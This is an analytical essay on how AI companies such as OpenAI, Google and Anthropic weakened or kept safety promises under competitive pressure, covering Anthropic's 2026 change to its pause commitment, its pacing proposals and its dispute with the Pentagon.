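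Companies that expect to compete for years can escape the trap by making their promises conditional on each other. If A keeps testing only while B does, B can gain $1 billion once by skipping tests but loses $6 billion in every later round. This works only if each company can check whether the other is testing. It also fails if either company thinks the next model will settle the race, because then there are no later rounds. People who expect AGI soon are rather likely to think that.

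A company can also escape by caring more about the disaster. If A also counts harm to the public, and so treats a disaster as a $200 billion loss, each skipped set of tests costs it $6 billion. That is more than the $4 billion it would gain in sales, so A keeps its promise even if B doesn't. A mission is supposed to have this effect, so the example doesn't excuse a mission-driven company that drops a promise merely because its rivals have. It needs a further reason, for instance that keeping the promise wouldn't make anyone safer because customers and researchers would move to a less careful rival.

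### Five promises and what became of them

| Promise | Original version | What happened later | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer to help a rival, 2018 | To "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that came close to AGI first | OpenAI has neither used the promise nor publicly withdrawn it | None |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, for work on controlling superhuman AI | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without having provided the compute | Other research teams would take on the work |
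| OpenAI's release rule, 2023 | No release of a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards | Since April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The adjustment would respond to a change in the wider risk |
| Google's list of excluded uses, 2018 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | In February 2025 Google replaced the list with a commitment to oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Global competition for leadership in AI |
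| Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 | To pause if its safeguards weren't ready for a more dangerous model | Since February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | A careful company that paused alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace |

OpenAI's offer to help a rival addressed the underlying problem, because two organisations working together are no longer racing each other. But OpenAI decides whether another project is safety-conscious enough to deserve help and whether it is close to success. With several companies only months apart, OpenAI can always say that none of them qualifies.

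The computing pledge was smaller than it sounded, since it covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI has not published figures that outsiders could use to check what it provided. The pledge was always going to be hard to keep, because chips used by a safety team can't serve paying customers at the same time.

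OpenAI attached conditions to its 2025 provision for relaxing safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The public announcement is the most useful condition because it makes quietly weakening safeguards harder. But a policy of matching rivals keeps standards high only if the rivals' standards are high to begin with, and one careless competitor is enough to lower everyone's.

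Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained Google's change by writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. This competition is between countries as well as companies, but the reasoning is still that if Google stays out, somebody worse may take its place. Military contracts are also worth a lot of money.

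### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because the company had made the firmest promise. In versions of its safety policy before 2026, it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. On 24 February 2026 it split the policy into what it plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the second part unilaterally. It also introduced regular reports on the risks of its models and a published roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

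Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the new version. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some safeguards it would need for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had written that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

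Nearly every account of the decision mentions competition. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

The impossibility of some safeguards is an odd reason to drop a commitment to pause. The old policy was meant to make Anthropic wait if nobody could yet make a model safe. Anthropic's real reason was that it concluded waiting while others continued would do more harm than good, and to its credit, it said so openly. It could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it always met them, but it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

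The change was also less sudden than it looked. The 2023 policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency in which a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic added in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The 2026 version came close to making this exception the normal policy.

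Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clearly no competitor will have one soon. It will then hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, in which case it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which a competitor is close behind and less careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and that version keeps the appendix of commitments related to competitors.

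Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic can reply that it always described the policy as a living document, but reserving the right to amend a promise is different from making the promise depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic had meant the promise to depend on rivals, it could have written that down in 2023. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it changed the policy. There is no sign that investors asked for the change, though a company that may have to stop work at any moment is harder to finance.

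### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's case for loosening the commitment depends on a broader argument, which is also the company's reason for existing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a recent version, which comes down to four claims:

1. Quite a few organisations can build powerful AI, and some of them will do so whatever a careful company decides.
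2. The danger depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models.
3. A careful company among the leaders makes the others more careful. They copy its methods, and they compete with it for staff and customers who care about safety.
4. The good it does in this way outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the competition.

It would follow that the careful company should stay at the frontier instead of withdrawing.

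Amodei offers evidence for the third claim. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Safety frameworks spread in a similar way after 2023. But job candidates have good reason to praise whatever their new employer is proud of, so rivals may be getting a distorted picture of what attracts people.

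The argument depends most on the fourth claim. Amodei admits a "real tension", since a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety practices. That is a bad trade if the industry's best practices are still far from good enough. Nobody has measured either effect. Withdrawal isn't the only alternative to leading, since Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still influence its rivals, though less powerfully, without being in the lead. A laboratory six months behind might keep much of its influence while accelerating the field less.

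The argument also has the same weakness as OpenAI's defence of its restructuring, because it would justify dropping any safeguard that threatened the company's position at the frontier. The one limit Amodei offers is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That limit depends entirely on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, who have strong reasons not to reach that conclusion.

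To be more than an excuse, the argument has to rule something out. It would be in serious trouble if Anthropic gained a clear lead and did not use it to slow down, since the company has promised to do so in exactly that case. It would also be in trouble if Anthropic's safeguards sank to the level of its rivals', because then it would have no better example to set. And it would be weaker if rivals copied Anthropic's loopholes as readily as its precautions. This last may already have happened once, as OpenAI's 2025 provision for relaxing safeguards closely resembles the footnote that Anthropic had added the year before. (OpenAI may equally well have thought of it independently.)

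### Slowing down alone or together

During 2026 Anthropic's leaders began to call for slower progress, nearly always on condition that others slowed down too. In June, days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps: companies would give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, democratic countries and their AI companies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

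On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic took the same position in its prospectus. It will accept the evaluators on its own, but the rest of the plan has to apply across the industry. In the prospectus, Anthropic also describes a business plan that depends on using AI to build better AI, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors therefore had little reason to expect a voluntary slowdown.

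Five weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic went somewhat further. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). During the delay, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

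Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. He had recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level of capability. Anthropic's waits would then total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under Amodei's recommendation.

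Other critics think Amodei is asking for too little even from the industry as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

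The six-week delay is still a real but modest sacrifice, and Anthropic made it without any promise from its competitors. The evaluators may matter more in the long run, because companies can't make promises conditional on each other unless someone can check whether they keep them. Anthropic has now given METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the access to do this. Investors didn't seem to mind, and The Straits Times reports that the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. A shortage of money would be a harder test. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the commentator Rohan Sharma (2026) advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that situation, and its compute commitments will make a pause more expensive from late 2027.

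### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month that it gave up its commitment to pause, Anthropic refused, at considerable cost, to drop its limits on using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It was already supplying Claude to the US military under a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose.

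President Trump then announced that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and said the agreement limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

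Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

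The appeal ruling is awkward for any company with a mission of this kind. A company needs some continuing control over its models to keep a promise about how customers use them, and the judges treated that control as grounds for excluding the company.

The refusal is the best evidence so far against Lévesque's claim that AI companies resolve every tension in favour of their financial interest. The contract was small, at most 0.6% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, but the federal ban and the designation threatened much more. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. It could have tried to settle on the Pentagon's terms before selling shares to the public, but it didn't. The refusal also pleased many employees and users, and Claude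 briefly became the most downloaded app in Apple's American store, but nobody could have counted on these commercial benefits outweighing the federal government's anger.

The refusal also bears on the worry that the argument for staying at the frontier can justify anything. Anthropic's leaders refused even though that argument implied that they should give in. A rival was ready to supply the Pentagon, so refusing would not obviously prevent any harmful use, and it put the company's position at risk. The leaders seem to have treated the two military uses as things Anthropic itself must not take part in, and the pause as a tool worth keeping only if it reduced the total danger. The distinction is defensible, but outsiders could not have known in advance which of Anthropic's promises belonged to which group.

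Legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that the companies responded differently because of their legal design. They call Anthropic a socially oriented for-profit. It exists mainly to pursue safe AI, and the trust that supervises it takes none of its profits, so its directors can't easily present a controversial contract as serving the mission. OpenAI, in their view, has become an income-generating for-profit. Its nonprofit owns a large stake and spends the proceeds on health and other causes, so its directors can treat a military contract as a way to fund those causes.

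This is a plausible account of how OpenAI might justify such contracts, and the nonprofit does have a reason to welcome revenue because it holds a stake in the company. The account is less convincing as an explanation of Anthropic's actions. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board in February 2026, and no public evidence shows that the trustees played any part in the refusal. That month, the same structure also allowed Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. Eldar and Ørberg compare two companies that differ in their founders, customers and political connections as well as their legal form.

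The convictions of Amodei and the other founders explain the refusal at least as well as the company's structure does. They had taken a public position on both uses and hired many people who agreed with them. The structure may have helped by making it harder for investors to punish them, which is a smaller role than Eldar and Ørberg give it. The structure would be tested more clearly if the Pentagon made the same demand when the chief executive was not a founder and the trust had chosen most of the directors.
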